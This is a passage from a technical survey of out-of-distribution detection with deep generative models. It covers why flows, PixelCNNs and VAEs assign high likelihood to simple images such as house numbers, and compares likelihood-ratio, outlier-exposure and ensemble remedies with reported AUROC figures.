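A large enough KL divergence for OOD data would outweigh the entropy difference. The divergence would be infinite if house numbers lay outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, because a perfect model would then give them zero density. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that both distributions have the same support when they claim that even a perfect model can fail. This holds in the Gaussian example, where every value from $Q$ is also an ordinary value for $P$, but Zhang and colleagues reject the assumption for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If they are right, the finite KL divergence is a sign that the model is wrong.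 Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

The KL divergence also varies in ways we cannot predict from entropy. The residual flow in the table above detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.880 after training on FashionMNIST, although digits are simpler than clothes and earlier models gave the digits higher likelihoods. The researchers had enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the gray values into three color channels. Neither step adds much information, so the entropy difference should be about the same as before. The KL terms must have changed, because of the new format, the different model or both.

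Another experiment in the same paper used pure Gaussian noise as the OOD data and varied its strength. Glow models trained on CelebA started detecting the noise at about the same low strength as models trained on SVHN, while models trained on CIFAR-10 needed stronger noise. The researchers consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's, so they conclude that entropy alone can't explain the difference.

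For the original pair, CIFAR-10 would receive a higher average likelihood than SVHN only if the KL divergence were more than four times the estimated 0.332 bits per dimension. SVHN's lower entropy explains why house numbers receive higher likelihood when the divergence is that small, but not why the divergence is so small for a model trained only on animals and vehicles.

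## Comparing two likelihoods instead of thresholding one

A model trained on CIFAR-10's photos of animals and vehicles gives house numbers high likelihoods partly because smooth, simple images are easy for almost any image model to predict. We can correct for this by comparing the model's likelihood for an image with that of a second, less specialized model. If the second model predicts the image just as well, training on animals and vehicles didn't help the first model predict it, and the image is probably unfamiliar.

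### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

If both densities are known, the best test flags an input when the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density, $h_1(x)/h_0(x)$, exceeds a threshold $t$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more OOD inputs.

To see why, compare the ratio test with any other test that has the same false-alarm rate. Let $A$ be the inputs that only the ratio test flags, and $B$ those that only the other test flags. The two tests agree everywhere else. Since their false-alarm rates are equal, $A$ and $B$ have the same in-distribution probability, say $a$. Every input in $A$ has a ratio above $t$, so the OOD probability of $A$ is more than $ta$. Every input in $B$ has a ratio of at most $t$, so the OOD probability of $B$ is at most $ta$. The ratio test therefore detects more OOD inputs than the other test. This is true at every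 false-alarm rate, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

In practice we can estimate $h_0$ from the training data, but we have to guess $h_1$. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, describe a whole family of detectors as different guesses. Each detector uses a reference model $r$ in place of $h_1$, and flags inputs for which

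$$S(x)=\log r(x)-\log p_\theta(x)$$

is high. With base-2 logarithms, $S$ is the number of bits that the reference model would save, compared with the main model $p_\theta$, in storing the input.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the incoming data, which causes so much trouble for a single likelihood, cancels when we average $S$. For in-distribution data from $P$ and OOD data from $Q$, this leaves

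$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S]-\mathbb{E}_P[S]=\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)\big]-\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|r)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|r)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much worse the main model describes OOD data than in-distribution data, and the second measures the same for the reference model. On average, the score ranks the two kinds of data correctly only if the first bracket is larger. A reference model that describes OOD data badly can therefore reverse the ranking again.

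### A model of the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an input as a background plus a semantic part, such as a shoe on a black field. They want a reference model that captures only the background, and they build it from the training data:

1. Train the main model on the original data.
2. Make corrupted copies of the data by selecting each value with probability $\mu$ and replacing it with a random one.
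3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the copies, optionally with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights.
4. Flag inputs for which the main model has too small an advantage over the second.

The corruption should destroy the shapes of the clothes but preserve cruder statistics, such as how much of an image is black.

In an invented example, an image of clothing and an image of a digit have ten pixels each. The clothing image has four background pixels and the digit image has eight. Both models give each background pixel a probability of 0.9. The main model has learned the shapes of clothes, so it gives each clothing pixel 0.2, but it gives each pixel of the digit's stroke 0.05. The background model gives 0.05 to each clothing pixel and each stroke pixel.

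| | Main model | Background model | Main ÷ background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | $0.9^4\times0.2^6\approx0.00004$ | $0.9^4\times0.05^6\approx0.00000001$ | $4^6=4{,}096$ |
| Digit | $0.9^8\times0.05^2\approx0.001$ | $0.9^8\times0.05^2\approx0.001$ | $1$ |

The main model assigns the digit about 26 times the likelihood of the clothing, which is a likelihood reversal. In the ratio of the two models' likelihoods, every factor of 0.9 cancels, and the clothing scores far higher than the digit.

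The cancellation has to be very accurate in a real image. If the main model assigned each background pixel a probability 2% higher than the background model did, 400 extra background pixels would multiply an image's likelihood ratio by about 2,750, almost enough to offset the clothing's advantage.

With PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the ratio raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994. The log-ratios of the digits clustered around 0, as in the example. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.095 to 0.930.

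Ren and colleagues developed the method for the practical problem of identifying bacteria from DNA fragments when many of the bacteria in a sample may be unknown to science. They trained a sequence model on 250-letter fragments from ten genera discovered before 2011, then tested it on 60 genera discovered from 2016 onward. The likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria but is a poor guide to which one a fragment came from. Likelihood alone reached an AUROC of 0.626, while the ratio reached 0.755, the best of the methods they compared. Given one fragment from a familiar genus and one from a new genus, the ratio still ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, and it tended to do worse on new genera that are genetically close to the familiar ones.

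The results depend heavily on $\mu$ and $\lambda$. For the bacteria, the researchers chose them using 60 other genera, discovered between 2011 and 2016, and a real laboratory could do the same. For FashionMNIST, they used the typed letters of NotMNIST. Across nine combinations of settings, the AUROC on NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798, and six of the nine were below 0.5.

They nevertheless call the settings easy to tune. When they tuned on lightly corrupted images of clothes instead of real OOD data, the resulting settings still scored 0.958 on MNIST, but the same settings had scored only 0.414 on NotMNIST. A detector tuned this way would detect handwritten digits well but tend to rank typed letters as more normal than clothes.

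### A compressor

A lossless compressor can also serve as the reference model, since it uses few bits for images that it predicts well. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compress each image, divide the size of the result by the number of values to get $L(x)$, and score the image by

$$S(x)=\text{BPD}(x)-L(x).$$

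Comparing the model with a compressor requires no second round of training. In published figures, FLIF, a modern compressor, uses 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN. The PixelCNN that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2021 uses 1.07 fewer bits per dimension than FLIF on CIFAR-10 but only 0.80 fewer on SVHN, so SVHN now looks more anomalous than CIFAR-10.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and FLIF as the reference, Serrà and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN, from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA and from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100. These figures are somewhat inflated because the in-distribution scores came from Glow's training images. With new CIFAR-10 images as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.618, although a fair comparison would give 0.5.

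They describe the score as parameter-free, but the results depend on the compressor:

| Glow trained on | OOD data | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

A sensible rule is to use whichever compressor makes the smallest files, which was almost always FLIF. This rule requires no OOD data. It avoids the failure on MNIST but loses a good deal of detection performance on TinyImageNet.

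*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies the idea to diffusion models, using a complexity correction. It reports results comparable to those of the best detectors based on generative models at the time.

### A model of general images

PNG and FLIF encode images very differently from a neural network. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, instead trained the reference model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied collection of small pictures. The main model starts from a copy of this reference and then trains further on the in-distribution data. They scored new in-distribution images rather than training images, with these AUROCs for Glow:

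| Trained on | OOD data | Likelihood alone | PNG as reference | General Glow as reference | General PixelCNN++ as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a good model can perform badly as a reference. PixelCNN++ predicts images better than Glow does, but its advantage is much larger on CIFAR images than on SVHN house numbers, so the score ranks the CIFAR images as more anomalous. With PixelCNN++ as both the main model and the reference, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.944.

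The bottom row shows that a poor reference can also harm a detector that already worked. Likelihood alone separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly in this direction, and the PNG correction made the separation much worse.

A reference model helps more when its training data is closer to the OOD data. In a test on brain scans, Schirrmeister and colleagues used one type of MRI image as in-distribution data and three other types as OOD data. The AUROC was 0.533 with likelihood alone, 0.683 with a general image model as the reference, and 0.783 with a reference trained on all the types of scan. But training that last reference required knowing the OOD types in advance.

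They also used the general images to train the main model, adding a penalty that pushes it to give these images lower likelihoods than the reference model does. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.668 to 0.845. I don't expect a gain this large elsewhere, because both CIFAR datasets were drawn from Tiny Images, so the penalty may have used images very similar to the OOD test images.

### A model of nearby pixels

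Zhang and colleagues found a way to build a reference without extra data or corruption. Instead of predicting each pixel from all the earlier ones, as a full PixelCNN does, their local model $p_l$ uses only those within $h=3$ rows and columns, so it can learn textures and edges but not the shape of a horse. They score images by the ratio of the full model to the local one:

$$\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_l(x)}.$$

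A low ratio means that knowing the rest of the image did not help to predict its pixels. The average scores, in bits per dimension, show how much is left after the subtraction:

| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model | Advantage of full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 | 0.11 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
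| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |

Modeling long-range structure saves about 400 bits on a typical CIFAR-10 image and almost none on an SVHN house number or a CelebA face. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.074 to 1.000 on MNIST, from 0.113 to 0.969 on SVHN and from 0.602 to 0.949 on CelebA.

These are among the best results of any ratio method. But the researchers excluded CIFAR-100 because it shares some classes with CIFAR-10, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method detects hard, near OOD inputs. The method also relies on OOD images having familiar textures and unfamiliar large-scale structure. It might miss an image with the opposite combination, because a strange texture lowers both likelihoods. $h$ also has to stay small, since the local model becomes identical to the full one as $h$ grows.

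### Refitting the model to one input

The background and compressor methods do not transfer well to variational autoencoders. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained a VAE on CIFAR-10. The background method reached an AUROC of only 0.265 on SVHN, and the compressor score with PNG reached only 0.032 on random noise, which likelihood alone detects perfectly. The VAE's negative log-likelihood was only 1.86 bits per dimension higher for noise than for CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.33 for Glow. Noise compresses very poorly, so the compressor correction was larger than the VAE's gap.

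Their alternative is to compare the VAE with a version of itself refitted to the test input. To score an image, they calculate the VAE's lower bound on its log-likelihood, $\mathcal{L}(x;q)$, where $q$ is the encoder's distribution of hidden codes. They then adjust the encoder by gradient steps to raise the bound for that one image, and calculate it again. The likelihood regret is the improvement:

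$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\max_q \mathcal{L}(x;q)-\mathcal{L}(x;q_{\text{encoder}}).$$

For a familiar image, the encoder's initial output should already be good, so the regret should be small. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.193 to 0.875, but CelebA remained difficult, at 0.714. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.201 to 0.988. Computing the regret took less than 0.3 seconds per image.

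The decoder has to stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues refitted it along with the encoder, the AUROC on SVHN fell back to 0.195, because the two together can adapt to almost any single image.

Likelihood regret differs from the other ratios in an important way. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is the KL divergence from $q$ to the correct distribution of codes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;q)=\log p_\theta(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

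Subtracting one bound from the other cancels $\log p_\theta(x)$ and leaves a measure of how much worse the encoder's codes were than the best available ones. The method uses this gap to detect the encoder's unreliability on unfamiliar inputs, which is a nuisance when the goal is to estimate likelihood. Improving the encoder so that it also found good codes for house numbers would therefore make detection worse.

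### Upper levels against all levels

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, object that earlier ratios rely on knowledge of the OOD data to choose the kind of corruption, the compressor or the tuning. They therefore look for a reference likelihood inside the model.

A hierarchical VAE has several levels of codes, $z_1$ to $z_L$. The lowest levels mostly describe fine detail and the highest describe overall content. A model trained on clothes can reconstruct a handwritten digit surprisingly well if it has all the codes, because the lowest ones describe strokes and edges of any kind. So the researchers calculate a second bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, for which the encoder supplies only the codes above level $k$. The model fills in the lower codes by drawing what usually goes with the upper ones in its training data. The score is

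$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x)=\mathcal{L}(x)-\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

Digits reconstructed from the upper codes look increasingly like clothes, so the second bound is much lower than the first and the score is high. As with likelihood regret, $\log p_\theta(x)$ cancels, leaving a comparison of errors in the codes.

Havtorn and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection on a wide range of known failure cases, but one of their illustrations suggests a weakness. When a model of celebrity faces reconstructed an image from progressively higher levels, sunglasses first became ordinary glasses and then disappeared. Sunglasses are rare but in-distribution, so the score probably also penalizes unusual images from the training distribution.

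### Fine-tuned language models and their base models

Most of these image results date from 2019 to 2021, and papers from 2026 still treat the reversal as an open problem. For text, a general reference model is now much easier to find. Developers commonly start with a language model pretrained on an enormous range of text and fine-tune it on a narrower collection, so they already have both models. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of language models appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025, divide the base model's likelihood by the fine-tuned model's. Their results with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 include these AUROCs:

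| Fine-tuned on | OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | Requests of two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
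| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Text length causes the reversal in the first row, the most extreme in the table. Each extra word multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1, and newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of words might have removed much of the problem, so the improvement from 0.008 overstates what the ratio adds.

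The first two rows are also easy for other methods. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) had reported near-perfect detection of text from other domains by measuring distances between a pretrained model's internal features, without fine-tuning. The requests are a better test because the OOD examples come from the same domain as the in-distribution ones. On these, the ratio beat the other detectors that did not use class labels. A method that did use the labels reached 0.982 on CLINC150.

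The ratio did worse than likelihood on text messages. Using the base model as the reference assumes that OOD text will be ordinary language, but spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and the base model assigns low probability to those messages too. With the larger 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the ratio's AUROC fell to 0.810. Fine-tuning the reference model on actual spam raised the AUROC with the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.000. We would expect this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma once the detector has a good model of the alternative, but it requires examples of the spam.

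Short questions were harder still. For MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.214 on general reading-comprehension questions and 0.130 on yes-or-no questions, so it mostly ranked them as more normal than mathematics problems. Because fine-tuned models often respond strangely outside their field, the researchers let the model answer first and applied the ratio to the answer. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them.

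This helped, but the best version of the score depended on the model. For MetaMath, the ratio for the answer given the question did best, with AUROCs of 0.739 and 0.751 on the same two sets of questions. For a model fine-tuned on legal text, that version scored only 0.392 and 0.131, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.908 and 0.888. A developer would need some out-of-field questions to choose the right version.

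## Model error and what image models learn

A likelihood ratio corrects for the high densities that image models give to simple images, but it does not show whether those densities are mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, who rejected the typical-set explanation, argue that they are. If images of house numbers lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, their correct density is zero, and a model that gives them a high density has estimated it badly.

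### A small error that reverses the ranking

A model that wrong might be expected to generate strange images and score poorly on new photographs, and these models do neither. Zhang and colleagues use an example to show that this is possible. Suppose that a distribution has a million valid outcomes, each with a probability of $10^{-6}$. A model of it wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 invalid outcomes and spreads it evenly among them:

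| | Number of outcomes | Total probability | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,000,000 | 0.99 | $0.99\times10^{-6}$ |
| Invalid | 10,000 | 0.01 | $1.00\times10^{-6}$ |

Every invalid outcome is now slightly more probable than every valid one, so a likelihood detector has an AUROC of 0. Yet the average log-likelihood of valid outcomes falls only from −13.816 to −13.826, and 99% of the model's samples are valid. If there were only 100 invalid outcomes, giving them 0.01% of the probability would be enough to produce the same AUROC.

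The real reversal is far larger, since a typical house number has about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. We can roughly estimate how much misplaced probability this requires. Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension on that dataset, which suggests that there are about $2^{6320}$ different house-number images. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.389 bits per dimension on SVHN, giving each house-number image a probability of about $2^{-7340}$. Together they would receive about $2^{-1020}$ of the model's probability. This calculation treats all house numbers as equally likely and ignores the SVHN model's errors, but the share is negligible on any reasonable estimate. The model would never generate a house number in practice, and moving this probability back to photographs would not measurably raise their likelihood. Training to maximize likelihood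 therefore does almost nothing to correct the error.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove a related result in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite list of other images, there is another density that has the same value at every training image and an arbitrarily high value at every listed image. They construct it by taking probability from the space between training images and concentrating it in tiny regions around the listed ones. Both densities give the training set the same likelihood, so the choice between them depends on the model's inductive bias, the preference for some solutions that comes from its architecture and training.

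The premise of Zhang and colleagues remains untestable, because we would expect a collection to contain no house numbers whether the true probability of house numbers were zero or $2^{-1020}$. Their account also requires OOD images to occupy a much smaller volume than the training images, which they find plausible because far more combinations of pixels form a texture than a smooth surface. Kamkari and colleagues object separately that models also misrank their own generated samples.

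### Predicting pixels from their neighbors

The example doesn't explain why real models misplace probability on house numbers in particular. Kirichenko and colleagues trace this to the coupling layers in flows such as RealNVP and Glow. In these layers, a network uses a copied part of the input, $x_{\text{id}}$, to shift and scale the rest:

$$y_{\text{change}}=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot e^{\,s(x_{\text{id}})}.$$

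Here $t$ holds the shifts, $s$ holds the logarithms of the scales, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The layer adds the sum of the $s$ values to the volume term, so larger scales raise the likelihood. But they also magnify the transformed values and push the noise point away from the center of its Gaussian, which lowers the likelihood. Large scales therefore raise the likelihood overall only if $x_{\text{change}}+t$ is close to zero, so $-t$ must accurately predict the pixels the network isn't given.

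In a flow with a single coupling layer, a value predicted with error $e$ contributes $s-\tfrac12e^2\exp(2s)$ to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the best scale $\exp(s)$ is $1/\sigma$, and the average contribution is $-\ln\sigma-\tfrac12$. Halving the errors therefore adds $\ln 2$ nats, or one bit, per value. The layer changes 1,536 of the 3,072 values in a small color image, so this adds 1,536 bits per image, nearly half of the log-likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

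In the usual design, hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard. Each hidden pixel has visible neighbors, usually of similar color, so the network can predict it without representing what the image shows. A RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, although its training data contained no digits. Its scales were especially large in plain backgrounds and other areas of uniform color. Another RealNVP, trained on ImageNet, predicted the pixels of celebrities' faces in the same way. Neighboring pixels in random noise carry no information about each other, which is consistent with the very low likelihood these models give to noise.

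The mechanism also helps explain an earlier result. When Nalisnick and colleagues held Glow's volume term constant across images, the reversal came from the noise term instead. If the scales can't vary between images, accurate predictions for smooth images leave small remainders, which put those images closer to the center of the noise distribution. PixelCNN has no coupling layers, but it also predicts each pixel from others, including its neighbors. Kirichenko and colleagues studied only flows with coupling layers, but they expect many of their conclusions to hold for other kinds of flow.

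### Layers that pass information to each other

Hiding the neighbors is not enough to stop accurate prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP with three coupling layers on FashionMNIST, using masks that each hide half of the image. They then gave it handwritten digits:

1. The first layer transforms the bottom half using the top half. Its prediction of the bottom half is poor.
2. The second layer transforms the top half using the new bottom half, and predicts it almost perfectly.
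3. The third layer does the same for the bottom half, again almost perfectly.

A network trained only on images of clothes can't infer the top half of a digit from the bottom half. Instead, the first layer writes information about the top half into the bottom half, and the second layer reads it back. The researchers call this co-adaptation. It works on digits because the layers have learned a general way to store and recover image content. Large patches of one color make the storage easier, which again favors simple images.

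The noise points also keep much of the image's appearance. When the researchers averaged the noise points for 40 slightly noisy copies of a digit, they could see the digit's edges in the average. In another test, they used a RealNVP trained on CelebA. They replaced the part of the noise point that corresponds to the middle of an image, then ran the flow backward. The rest of the image came back almost unchanged, even for house numbers, and the model filled the middle with a face. So the flow had learned something about faces but still gave house numbers high likelihood.

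### How much of the likelihood depends on the training collection

Schirrmeister and colleagues compared the likelihoods that different Glow models give to the same images. Models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images ranked the images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.96 between any two models.

Training on a specific collection also improved the scores surprisingly little. Glow averaged 3.40 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 when trained on it from scratch and 3.41 when trained on the general collection. The gap was larger for SVHN, where the scores were 2.07 and 2.34. The general collection includes some CIFAR images, but removing them made little difference.

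Another experiment used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. The researchers combined the wave strengths of one image with the wave positions of another. The combined images looked much more like the images that supplied the positions, but their likelihoods had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the positions.

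Glow still captures information about content, but this information makes up a small part of the likelihood. Glow sets aside parts of its noise point at three successive stages, and the last stage captures more of an object's overall shape. When Schirrmeister and colleagues scored images by that stage's contribution alone, the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 model rose from 0.088 to 0.929 on SVHN and from 0.693 to 0.828 on scenes. This did not reduce the model's likelihood, because the model did not change. But the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.517 to 0.600, so the last stage distinguishes poorly between similar kinds of photographs.

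### Changing the architecture

If the architecture causes the error, changing it should change the reversal. Kirichenko and colleagues first changed the masks while keeping the flow's size the same. With the checkerboard mask, flows trained on FashionMNIST and CelebA showed the usual reversals. Hiding half of the image at a time improved the ranking, but the OOD images still had higher average likelihoods. A third mask divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one, so information must pass through several layers before it returns to the same quadrant. With this mask, clothes scored higher than digits on average, but faces still scored slightly lower than house numbers.

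They also added a bottleneck to the networks inside the coupling layers, leaving too few values to copy an image in detail. With a bottleneck of 50 or 10 values, the FashionMNIST model gave clothes much higher likelihoods than digits. Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits and left that of clothes about the same. It helped the CelebA model less, which still gave SVHN images slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images. Zhang and colleagues say such changes improve detection at the expense of in-distribution likelihood.

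The trade-off is clearest in an experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues. They replaced Glow's convolutional networks, which build their outputs from small neighborhoods of pixels, with fully connected networks, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, but the score on FashionMNIST worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, an increase of about 1,500 bits per image. The new model also had a quarter as many layers, which probably explains some of that increase.

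Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, changed the noise distribution instead. Data often fall into separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, but a Gaussian has one peak. A flow can stretch and bend the Gaussian but can't split it, so some density remains in the gaps between clusters. In a test with two clusters of points in a plane, a flow with Gaussian noise gave points in the gap an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 it gave the data. With a two-peaked noise distribution, the points in the gap scored −40.11. In ten dimensions, the flow with Gaussian noise gave the gap much higher likelihoods than the data.

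For images, they trained models on trousers and sneakers and assigned each class to its own peak. The average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits rose from 1,648 to 2,822 for a VAE and from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow, enough to remove the reversal. Moving the peaks further apart had relatively little effect on the likelihood of new trousers and sneakers. Training on sneakers alone, with one peak, gave the digits an average of about 1,600 for both models, so simpler training data does not explain the improvement.

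Much of the method's effect probably comes from the distance between the peaks. Glow's peaks were 100 standard deviations apart, so a point halfway between them has a log-density 1,250 nats lower than a point at either peak. The method also needs labels or tight clusters. For CIFAR-10, Kamoi and Kobayashi used only one cluster of similar images from each of two classes, and even then the effect on Glow was limited.

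These interventions change the ranking without changing the datasets, so the reversal can't be a property of the data alone. None of them shows that the true density of house numbers is zero. The mechanism also predicts that reversals should be less common for inputs without neighboring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on one class of events from each of two particle-physics tables and got AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88 for detecting the other class. Flows trained on a classifier's features also did much better than flows trained on pixels.

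### Training against known outliers

A more direct remedy is to show the model some OOD images during training and penalize it for giving them high likelihood. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outlier exposure. They fine-tuned PixelCNN++ with a margin loss, which *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) later applied to a RealNVP for mobile robots. If $\ell(x)$ is the negative log-likelihood, the loss for a pair of images is

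$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma+\ell(x_{\text{in}})-\ell(x_{\text{out}})\big).$$

It falls to zero once the outlier's log-likelihood is at least $\gamma$ lower than that of the in-distribution image.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar objective to test whether PixelCNN++ could separate clothes from digits. They trained five models normally and trained five others to also lower the likelihood of MNIST images. The average AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So two models can predict clothes almost equally well but differ on whether digits are generally more likely than clothes. This is strong evidence that the architecture can represent a good detector but ordinary training does not produce one.

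However, the correction may apply only to the outliers used in training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to give high likelihood to CIFAR-10 and low likelihood to CelebA, a collection of face images. The model separated those two collections clearly, but gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. When they used house numbers as the outliers instead, the model gave faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

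A varied set of outliers carries over better. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images as the outliers and scored images by plain likelihood. They compared the margin loss with their own loss, the penalty they also used alongside the likelihood ratio:

| OOD data | No outliers | Margin loss | Their loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 |
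| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |

The margin loss was also less stable, and detection sometimes worsened sharply late in training. With their own loss, plain likelihood did about as well as the likelihood ratio, so a separate correction was no longer necessary. However, Tiny Images is unusually similar to the CIFAR images, so a developer who can't collect outliers that resemble future inputs should expect results closer to those of the RealNVP experiments.

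### Disagreement between models

Choosing outliers would be unnecessary if the model's errors could be recognized directly. Choi and colleagues proposed training several models and treating disagreement between them as a sign of error. Their score is based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\text{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\operatorname{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

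The mean and variance are taken over the models, and a low score marks an input as OOD. They trained five models on the same data from different random starting points, with these AUROCs:

| Trained on | OOD data | One model's likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Glow) | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 (Glow) | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 (Glow) | ImageNet, shrunk | 0.938 | 0.956 |
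| CIFAR-10 (Glow) | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| FashionMNIST (VAE) | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |

WAIC also detected inputs that an attack had altered to raise their likelihood under a VAE. Its AUROC was 1.000, compared with 0 for likelihood. Disagreement between models should help most against such attacks, because an attack tailored to one model may not work on the others.

The SVHN result puzzled Choi and colleagues. In a test with simple Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the center, as likelihood is, so it should have missed images that fall inside the Gaussian shell. They suggested that the likelihoods of SVHN images are very sensitive to each model's initialization and setup.

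Other researchers have found the method unreliable. Nalisnick and colleagues failed to replicate the result with five Glow models, and they note that there is no rigorous argument for why WAIC should measure how well an input fits a model. Morningstar and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.06 on SVHN and found that WAIC's performance varied widely between pairs of datasets. In *The Signal in the Noise*, a five-model WAIC did worse than the paper's own detector in every comparison.

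The formula may explain some of this inconsistency. It subtracts a variance, which has squared units, from a mean. House numbers have an advantage of about 2,290 nats over CIFAR-10 photographs. If every model assigned the same likelihood to each photograph, a standard deviation of just 48 nats across models on house numbers would cancel that advantage. That standard deviation is only about 0.02 bits per dimension, so small differences between training runs could determine whether the method works.

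Disagreement between models also can't reveal an error they all share. Glow models rank images almost identically even when they are trained on entirely different collections, and five trained on the same photographs share their data as well as their architecture and objective. All five can give house numbers high likelihood because they predict pixels from their neighbors.

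## Local dimension as a measure of probability mass

Samples from even a single model give a clue to its error, because they almost never include the house numbers to which it assigns such high densities. Kamkari and colleagues therefore propose that a detector estimate both the density at an input and the probability mass around it. This requires measuring how much volume the model's density fills near the input.

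### High density in a thin region

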